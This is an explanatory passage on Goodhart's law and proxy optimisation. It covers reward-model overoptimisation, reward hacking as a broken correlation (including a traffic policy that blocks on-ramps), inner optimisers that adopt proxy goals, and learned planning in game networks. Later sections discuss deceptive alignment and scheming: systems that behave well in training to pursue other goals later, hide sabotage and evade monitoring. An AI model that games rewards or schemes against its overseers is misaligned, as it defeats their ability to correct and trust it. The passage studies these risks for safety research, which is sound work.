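Kwa and colleagues consider a measure whose error is independent of the target. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, and the target has a finite mean and a much thinner tail, the average target value among the selected items falls back to the population average in the limit of ever stronger selection. If the error's tail thins fast enough, as a normal error's does, and the target has no upper bound, that average rises without limit.

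Correlation is a poor warning sign here. It starts at 0.71 in both columns, and in the light-tailed column it falls to about 0.22 within the top 1 in 10,000, even though selection is working well. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general version of this for a jointly normal target and error, where the target varies more than the error. As the threshold rises, the correlation among the cases above it goes to zero while the target keeps improving. They call this case *benign*.

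Independence is the fragile assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad candidates and has a normal error, averaging zero, for the middling ones with target values between −1 and 1. Nothing about this error is heavy-tailed. Yet the highest proxy scores nearly all go to middling candidates, and the average target can never get past 1. (They give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

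In the cases so far, selecting on the proxy has at worst failed to improve the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law, and call it strong when more selection makes the target worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by making large errors most likely where the target is low. In one version, each doubling of the proxy threshold eventually cuts the average target value to a quarter of what it was. The decline is faster when the error has a thinner tail, so light tails aren't always safer when error and target are linked.

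### What happened with reward models

A *reward model* stands in for human raters and usually learns from people's choices between two answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising a reward model's score too far. Because human ratings would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" target and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences.

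They optimised each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n is a single round of selection among n answers, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to raise the score. In both cases they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

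reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The fitted constants α and β describe the initial gain and the later loss. For best-of-n, d is roughly √(ln n), so if β were zero, the gold score would grow about as slowly as the expected maximum of n normal draws. If β is above zero, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000, far more answers per prompt than it would be practical to pay people to compare.

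Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and were more robust to optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β shrank smoothly as the model grew. More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially, so the limit was the supply of labels.

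The language model's size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because with simple noise the gold score would have risen steadily with the proxy. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiments did not isolate this cause, and they left out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately.

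Heavy tails could also explain the decline, and they would undermine the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence by giving a few answers with enormous scores very slightly more often. But the scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing that a system could exploit this way. They therefore suspect that error and target were dependent in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

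### What later work has changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and fall in answer quality than for the exact formula.

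Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best attainable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and, in the model, give no information about the rest. A search can therefore at best choose the best of those 2M answers, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows roughly as the square root of log M.

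They tested the part of the law about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M accounted for just as much of it.

If the law holds, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. Faster scoring lets a search use a larger K, but raising K beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers, and have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model.

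More capable evaluators may not solve the problem either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason more before scoring are not necessarily harder to overoptimise.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy receives less true reward than the base policy.

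One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The target is a short total commute time, and the proxy is high average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds accompany shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The total commute time became about 25 times as long as under the base policy.

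The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy:

target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy reaches each situation and action to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The square-root term is an upper limit on what the part of the proxy unrelated to the target could have contributed. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or independent errors.

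In best-of-n selection, this protection is lost at small n. With normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.6, the guaranteed minimum gain in the target is positive up to n = 7 and negative from n = 8. Selection with larger n may still improve the target, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees that it will.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward, based on the square root of the χ² divergence from the base policy. The penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker, and it covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

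In the traffic simulator, the penalty cut total commuting time to about half the base policy's, close to the result of training on the target itself. Penalising changes in actions alone brought little or no improvement in the diabetes and pandemic policy simulators. For a language model, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a difference too small to be strong evidence for either. All these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer who can't measure the target would have to guess.

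### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work that found a reward is completely unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true one. Almost no proxy would meet that condition, but a search can be useful even if it is safe only under limited optimisation pressure. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped early would have kept the improvement. Their KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Developers can tell when to stop by occasionally measuring the target.

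A heavy tail in the target can help. If the independent error has a light tail, an extreme proxy score then usually reflects a high target value. Majka and El-Mhamdi list this as a case where Goodhart's law does not apply.

A developer can also cap the proxy so that no single error dominates the average. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the cap can itself distort the goal. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

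## The argument that trained systems adopt cheap goals

In the examples so far, people chose a proxy and a search then optimised it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can also produce a system whose own goal is a proxy, because a proxy can take much less computation to pursue than the target. They call this "proxy choice as pre-computation". The argument is informal and rests on four premises:

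1. The trained system searches for good actions or plans, and has limited computation for this each time it acts.
2. Working out which actions serve the target uses up a lot of that computation.
3. In the training environment, some proxy has a stable causal link to the target, so a system that pursues the proxy reliably scores well.
4. The outer optimiser selects systems by their results, whatever their inner objectives.

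If all four conditions hold, a system that pursues the proxy can get better results than one that pursues the target itself, because it uses the computation it saves to make better plans. The outer optimiser then keeps the system that pursues the proxy.

Someone or something still has to find out what serves the target. In this account the outer optimiser does that work once, during training, and the system doesn't repeat it for every decision. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a child in a world where evolution has made people care only about spreading their genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realise that doing so might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain needs no such reasoning. The faithful child might also get the reasoning wrong, which gives the proxy a second advantage. (Whether real human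 motives arose in this way is a separate question.)

The argument shows only that a system pursuing a proxy can outperform one pursuing the target. It does so only if it gains more from better planning than it loses by aiming at the wrong thing. The formula for a single selection, ρ · m(n), gives a rough estimate of this balance. If the faithful system can compare 10 plans per decision and the proxy-seeker 100, the proxy-seeker does better when the correlation between its proxy and the target is above about 0.61. The same tenfold reduction in computation per plan helps less when a system already has plenty of computation. If the two systems can compare 1,000 and 10,000 plans, the correlation must be above about 0.84.

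The fourth premise is the easiest to accept, because a score based on behaviour can't distinguish a system that seeks doors from one that seeks red things when every door is red. Training also selects slightly on a network's internals, for instance by penalising large weights, but Hubinger and colleagues describe this selection as very coarse.

### Do trained networks search?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours a network of finely tuned rules of thumb over one that searches. Researchers have since found some planning inside networks that play games.

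In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a small network with 1.29 million parameters. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. From the network's internal activity, simple statistical models called *probes* could predict more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. The researchers then altered that activity to make the network push a box in a different direction. This worked about half the time for a given direction, and 82.5 per cent of the time if any of the three alternatives counted as a success.

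The network therefore forms a plan and acts on it, but a system can form a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some parts of the network, which they call path channels, each represent a direction of movement. High activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network extends paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When two routes for the same box compete,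 the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two, both routes stayed active.

They also erased what the network had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks they trained separately. They conclude that inner optimisers that pursue a goal do exist.

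The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so an accurate measure of a path's value would fall as the path got longer, but the path channels don't record length. The network still tends to take the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited rate and the shorter one usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two paths.

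This looks like an example of the pre-computation argument, since the network gets most of the benefit of counting steps without counting them. However, nobody has shown that saving computation is the reason. A network built from repeated local operations might spread paths in this way even if counting took no computation. The same network probably does estimate path length elsewhere, by counting active squares, to predict its reward. The result is good evidence that an inner objective can differ from the training reward, but not that the computation needed for evaluation caused the difference.

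A second case is the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that this network represents future moves and relies on them in some positions. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced look-ahead up to seven moves and found evidence that the network considers several lines, though this varied greatly with the position.

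Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to see whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. A network can therefore contain something like search while its rules of thumb determine its behaviour.

All this evidence comes from small networks or from games that reward planning. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is still unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal. Sokoban is also a poor test of the second premise, because the network can easily evaluate the main target by seeing which boxes are on marked squares.

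There is still some reason to expect more search in systems with more varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can tune the system's responses directly, but must divide that effort among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which then supplies x bits in whatever situation arises. The total for each situation is

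(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, which raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5, so search is barely worth building. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 200, the best x is 100, which uses all of P for search and doubles the total from 50 to 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it explains why a greater variety of situations might favour search.

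### What a fixed-size network gains from saving time

An ordinary feedforward network passes every input through the same layers, so a goal that takes less time to evaluate doesn't make it produce an answer any sooner. It isn't obvious what advantage such a goal would provide.

A network that needs half its layers to judge whether a plan serves the target has only the other half for improving the plan, so a goal that takes fewer layers to evaluate may leave more for planning. The Sokoban network gives a rough idea of how much extra layers help. It runs three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine in sequence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which it saw the same picture repeatedly and its moves had no effect. The success rate rose by 4.7 per cent, with larger gains on levels that had longer solutions. On the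 levels it solved only with these extra steps, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The trained network also learned to get extra computation by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps, and the plan improved faster during them than at other comparable moments. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with pauses.

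Training had therefore produced a policy that gives up some reward for more computation, which is good evidence that computation was scarce. Six thinking steps add 54 layers to the nine that the network normally uses before its first move, but this sevenfold increase raised the success rate by only 4.7 per cent. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly. A proxy that freed just a few layers would have helped this network little, and would have done more harm than good if it made many mistakes.

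Memory further weakens the pressure to adopt goals that are quick to evaluate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system which can store intermediate results has more time to finish a calculation. The Sokoban network does this when it carries a plan from one step to the next. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers can also spend longer on a calculation, unless its developers penalise long reasoning.

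### Why not just store useful subgoals?

A system that keeps the intended target as its final goal can store rules about what serves that target, so it doesn't have to reason from first principles every time it acts. The child in the example could keep reproduction as its final goal and remember that stubbing a toe is bad for that goal, just as chess players avoid losing the queen without wanting queens for their own sake. Such a system can decide as fast as one that pursues a proxy, and it can still abandon a rule that stops serving the target.

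The most serious objection to the argument is probably that pre-computation explains why it is useful for a system to contain information about good proxies, but not why that information should be in the system's goal instead of its beliefs.

One reply is that a stored rule saves computation only if the system rarely checks whether the rule still serves the target, because each check takes computation. A system that never checks behaves just like a proxy-seeker in training, so the outer optimiser does not select it over a proxy-seeker, and its final goal has no effect on its behaviour.

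Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that proxies may develop first. Gradient descent changes each part of a network according to how much the change helps, given what the other parts already do. A model of how food affects reproduction is useless to a creature that can't yet find food. They therefore expect a system to become competent at pursuing proxies before it becomes faithful to the intended target, if it ever does.

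Storing a rule takes up space too. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses systems that decide to behave well in training for the sake of some other goal. Such a system could store the conclusion that it should do well, but this might take up as many parameters as storing a goal. Once the conclusion produces good behaviour, gradient descent might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. The same could happen to a faithful system's subgoals.

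Carlsmith also imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money that he will eventually spend on making paperclips, his real passion. Carlsmith would bet that the one who loves it is better at stacking, because that person would have more tastes and habits about bricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this as an argument about AI. But if a system's goals are a jumble of such tastes and habits, there may be no sharp line between storing a subgoal and wanting it for its own sake.

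None of these replies shows that a system must end up without the target. Limited computation explains why a system would come to contain proxies. To explain why it would contain only proxies, the argument must also appeal to the order in which abilities develop, the space needed to store the target, or training's inability to distinguish a system with only proxies from one that also has the target.

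### Does a varied environment break the link?

If the maze designers add blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the red-seeker's score falls and the outer optimiser is more likely to reject it. More variety in training should therefore remove proxies that are linked to the target only by accident.

Training in varied environments may not remove proxies that stay linked to the target almost everywhere. Avoiding injury, for example, helps a child to survive in a forest, in a desert and on a coast. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that complex environments might even increase the pressure towards proxies. A system that optimises for the intended target has more to compute in such an environment, so using a proxy saves more computation, and more proxies are available.

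One proposal is to choose training situations that expose these proxies. Each proxy that training could reach more easily than the target would need a situation where the two disagree and the system scores better by following the target. If ease of reaching a goal depends only on its length in bits, the number of these proxies grows exponentially with the length of the target. A target that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter proxies, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion. One well-chosen situation can expose many proxies at once, so the designers might need far fewer situations than that. But they would have to know where the proxies differ from the target. They would also have to score the system correctly against the target in each situation, which may take more resources than they have.

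Variety has two other drawbacks. In the toy model above, it makes search more worthwhile, so training varied enough to expose bad proxies may also make inner optimisers more common. A system can also learn exactly what the target is without adopting it as a goal. It might treat the target as a fact about its training and aim for high scores only as a means to something else.

### Time penalties and length penalties

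A penalty on running time can both reduce the problem and make it worse, and Hubinger and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword". Search takes time, so the penalty pushes the outer optimiser to work out good responses in advance, which makes inner optimisers less likely. But if an inner optimiser arises anyway, the penalty favours one with a proxy goal that is quick to evaluate, like the red-seeker in the maze with a time limit.

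"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes a separate argument about description length. A search procedure can be much shorter to write down than all the actions it would produce, so a length penalty makes inner optimisers more likely. The penalty probably also favours proxy goals, because many more goals fit the training data by accident than by matching the intended goal, and some of the accidental ones are likely to be shorter than any that match.

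| Penalty on | Chance that an inner optimiser arises | Goals it favours in those that arise |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Lower, because search takes time | Proxies that are fast to evaluate |
| Description length | Higher, because search is a compact way to encode many actions | Proxies that are short to describe |

In the example of evolution, early humans couldn't observe DNA or see how their actions affected the spread of their genes. To care about their genes directly, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which would take a lot of space to specify. Food and pain relate directly to sensory input, so goals about them can be short.

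The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a system adopts a proxy because it is faster to evaluate than the target, giving the system much more computation at run time should weaken the proxy's advantage. If the system adopts the proxy because it is shorter to describe, extra computation should make no difference, but a richer model of the world might help, because the system could then use a short pointer to the target instead of a full description.

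The second possibility makes the length argument seem weak for large networks. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague, though Hubinger defines it specifically as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. Carlsmith estimates that representing or pointing to a concept such as honesty would take at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler proxy could save no more than that.

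### Measures that charge for both

Levin complexity combines the two penalties by adding a program's length |p|, in bits, to the logarithm of its running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* expresses a similar preference as a probability. The speed prior of an output is the probability that the following procedure produces it. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, a program may run for 2ⁱ steps. Further tosses supply the program's bits, and each bit that the machine reads halves the time allowance.

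An extra bit of length therefore counts twice. The coin has to supply the right bit, which halves the probability, and reading the bit halves the time available. A program's contribution to the probability is roughly proportional to

2^(−2|p|) / time(p)

which corresponds to a charge of 2|p| + log₂ time(p).

Suppose a chess-playing system could judge positions in two ways. It could check whether a position leads to a forced win, which takes 300 bits to write down but 2⁶⁰ steps to evaluate, because the system has to play out the possible continuations. Or it could add up the values of the pieces, which takes 330 bits but only 2¹⁰ steps. The extra bits are needed to list those values. These figures are invented. Fewer bits and fewer steps are both better.

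| Measure | Forced win | Piece count | Goal it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 300 | 330 | Forced win |
| Levin complexity | 360 | 340 | Piece count |
| Speed prior | 660 | 670 | Forced win |

The short, slow goal scores better than piece counting on length alone, worse under Levin complexity, and slightly better under the speed prior. The list of piece values adds 30 bits to piece counting, which runs 2^50 times faster. That speedup offsets up to 50 extra bits of length under Levin complexity but only 25 under the speed prior. If the list took 20 extra bits instead of 30, piece counting would score better under both.

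A fixed limit on computation penalises slow goals much more than Levin complexity or the speed prior does, since a goal that takes 2⁶⁰ steps would never finish. Ordinary neural network training is closer to a fixed limit. The designers choose the number of layers beforehand, and gradient descent then searches for weights that use them well, without penalising each step. Conclusions about Levin complexity or the speed prior therefore don't apply directly to trained networks.

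### Do time penalties discourage deception?

AI-safety researchers took an interest in the speed prior early on. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) studies such priors, and its first author learned of the idea at a workshop funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety research group. Much of the later interest concerns systems that reason about their own training.

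A system might understand that it is in training and behave well to avoid modification, while intending to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Like a faithful system, a deceptive one has to work out what the target requires, but it must also look for a good moment to stop cooperating. A time penalty should therefore favour the faithful system over the deceptive one, though it also favours a fast proxy over the faithful system. Hubinger and colleagues warn that on hard tasks the extra reasoning might take very little time compared with the task itself.

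Paul Christiano raised a precise version of this question in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* A *minimal circuit* is the smallest network of logic gates that solves a given problem, and "daemon" is an older term for an unwanted inner optimiser. Christiano points out that if a daemon is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can remove it to produce a smaller circuit that still works. This rules out the most obvious kinds of proof that minimal circuits are daemon-free, which would remove the daemon to show that the original circuit wasn't minimal. A smaller circuit might still exist.

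Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that a minimal circuit can produce deceptive behaviour. Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it, and that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. The first assumption might hold for tasks such as "classify this image using these training examples", since people solve them with machine learning. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one, for which the minimal circuit is the same search procedure, so it will sometimes find and run a deceptive policy.

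The circuit itself uses no gates for deception, but the policy it finds may be deceptive, because the fastest way to search for a policy doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Hubinger concludes that a time penalty can't guarantee safety by itself, though it might still be part of a solution.

Hubinger's later argument needs a set of tasks for which the minimal circuit does search. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues speculated that a minimal circuit can't be an inner optimiser.

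A commenter on the post doubted that such tasks exist. If the policy found by the search is good, a smaller circuit might contain that policy directly and skip the search. At the extreme, that circuit could be a lookup table with the right action for every case. Hubinger replied that every gate counts towards the size of a minimal circuit. A table grows with each new task while a learning procedure stays the same size, so with enough tasks the learning procedure must be smaller. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where something like gradient descent would be hard to improve on.

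The commenter accepted that a lookup table would lose when the number of inputs is unlimited, but expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics. In this view, people use machine learning because they don't know enough to write those heuristics down, and a search for the smallest circuit would not depend on that knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what "fast" means, since the fastest program and the smallest circuit can be quite different.

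Another commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or any property of deception. It shows that if a minimal circuit misbehaves in any way on one task in a set, then there is a single larger task whose minimal circuit misbehaves. The case for expecting deception therefore depends entirely on how plausible the two assumptions are.

Carlsmith considers how much extra work scheming is likely to take. He uses the term *schemer* for a system that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a system has to work out that doing well serves its plan, and then keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence. Carlsmith thinks the first step might be easy, but that the checking could be hard if developers monitor the system closely and set traps.

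In a rough calculation, he supposes that a network with 1,000 layers can perform almost 10,000 steps in sequence, and that a schemer needs at least ten of them, about 0.1 per cent of its computation, to decide to do well in training. By his earlier estimate, a schemer's simpler goal would save at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably counts against schemers more than the simpler goal counts in their favour.

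The two percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how gradient descent trades one against the other. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion instead of working it out each time. He also says that both effects could be too small to matter if training doesn't optimise hard enough to respond to them.

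Developers could make speed matter more by limiting a model's computation or putting it under time pressure. Carlsmith notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger is more pessimistic because bigger models provide more computation, which lets simple but slow algorithms run for longer. If Hubinger is right, training penalises slow algorithms less as models get larger.

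Carlsmith's figures also show how much the pre-computation argument depends on its second premise. Suppose a proxy saves only 0.1 per cent of a system's computation. If the faithful version can compare 1,000 plans, the proxy-seeker can compare 1,001, which raises its expected best score by less than 0.01 per cent. The proxy-seeker would do worse overall if its proxy's correlation with the target were below about 0.9999. A goal that takes less computation to evaluate can win by allowing better plans only if evaluating the target takes up a large share of the system's computation, as it would for a child who had to reason from a stubbed toe to its chances of having children.

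## Limited planners that do better with a substitute goal

According to the pre-computation argument, a system with little computation may achieve more of its target by pursuing a substitute goal than by pursuing the target directly. Experiments with small simulated agents support this, but most of the substitutes that did better were no quicker to evaluate than the target.

The agents learn by reinforcement, which means that they receive a numerical reward after each action and try to collect as much as they can. The same reward normally judges the agent and guides it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two jobs. A designer's reward, which plays the part of the target, judges the agent's whole life, while an internal reward guides its choices. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

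R* = the internal reward R, from a stated set, that maximises the expected value of U(h) when R guides the agent

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does, and U(h) is the designer's total reward for that history. If the set includes the designer's own reward, the best internal reward does at least as well. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, adds that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a substitute, since it would already behave as well as possible under the designer's reward.

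One such limit is the time available for learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated an agent that lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's reward counts only the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Of the 3,240 internal rewards they tried, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. The penalty couldn't be too large, because an agent that valued water too highly ate too little. With unlimited time, the agent would have learned for itself that drinking makes eating possible.

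The best internal reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's experiments, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward favoured worms and penalised fish, because the agent could have learned to fish but would have died before catching enough to make up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps, the best internal reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms. An agent guided by the designer's own preferences needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps for fishing to be worthwhile. Worms were the better goal for a short life because the agent could learn to get them more easily, although it could recognise worms and fish equally quickly.

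### Planners with different limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent, drawn as a bird, lives on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

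The bird can see the worm, but it may have to look eight steps ahead to find a sequence of moves that ends in eating it. If it can plan only three steps ahead and the worm is further off, every move looks equally worthless and it chooses at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position:

internal reward = a · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b · (1 − 1/c)

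where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. They searched for the best weights a and b separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9.

At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it acts at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above it can always find the worm by planning, and no internal reward improved on the designer's. The bonus helped most at intermediate depths, where it made the bird search the corridors systematically until the worm came within planning range. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with the designer's reward.

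In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see the worm until reaching it or remember which corridors it had just found empty. In the next two experiments, the bird had a faulty model of its surroundings. One grid had a dark room with two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart, and the other had a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

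| Limit on the bird | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Can't tell two dark squares apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Misjudges the fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent in the first row remembers which corridors it has checked. In the other two rows it takes the best route around the obstacle.

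With the designer's reward, the bird that couldn't see the worm ate about once every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate once every 167. The first bird was probably repeating one useless route, which a planner that relies on a wrong model can do indefinitely. With the best internal reward, it ate about once every 13 steps, although its model still didn't help it predict where the worm was. That reward weighted the recency bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

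In the dark room, the designer's reward led the bird to walk in and out of the same side repeatedly, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing, so the bird took the long way round. The same penalty kept it away from the fan. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the best rewards for the two grids, each still worked well, which suggests that the rewards were suited to the bird's weakness more than to a particular grid.

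The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line as soon as possible. The agent learned from a coarse description of the arm's position and speed. A bonus for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail except the coarsest, and often helped more than a finer description would have.

These results are good evidence that a limited agent can serve its designer better with a different goal, but not that a substitute goal does better because it is quick to evaluate. Checking whether the bird has eaten takes almost no computation, whereas the recency bonus requires a record of when the bird last took each action in each place. The bird lacked the foresight, memory or accurate model it needed to connect its next move with a distant meal. The substitutes compensated by guiding its exploration or keeping it away from places it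 misunderstood.

In the planning experiment, the substitute was useful because it was hard to work out what serves the target, which supports one part of the pre-computation argument. But the researchers chose bonuses to suit each limit and tuned the weights by running the agents many times. Gradient descent or natural selection might not find the same substitutes.

### Counting the time spent on finding a substitute

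Tuning the internal reward took computation that the agent could perhaps have used to plan further ahead with the designer's reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore compared agents given the same computing time per decision. Some used all of it to plan with the designer's reward. Others used part of it to learn which internal reward produced the best results by the designer's measure, and the rest to plan.

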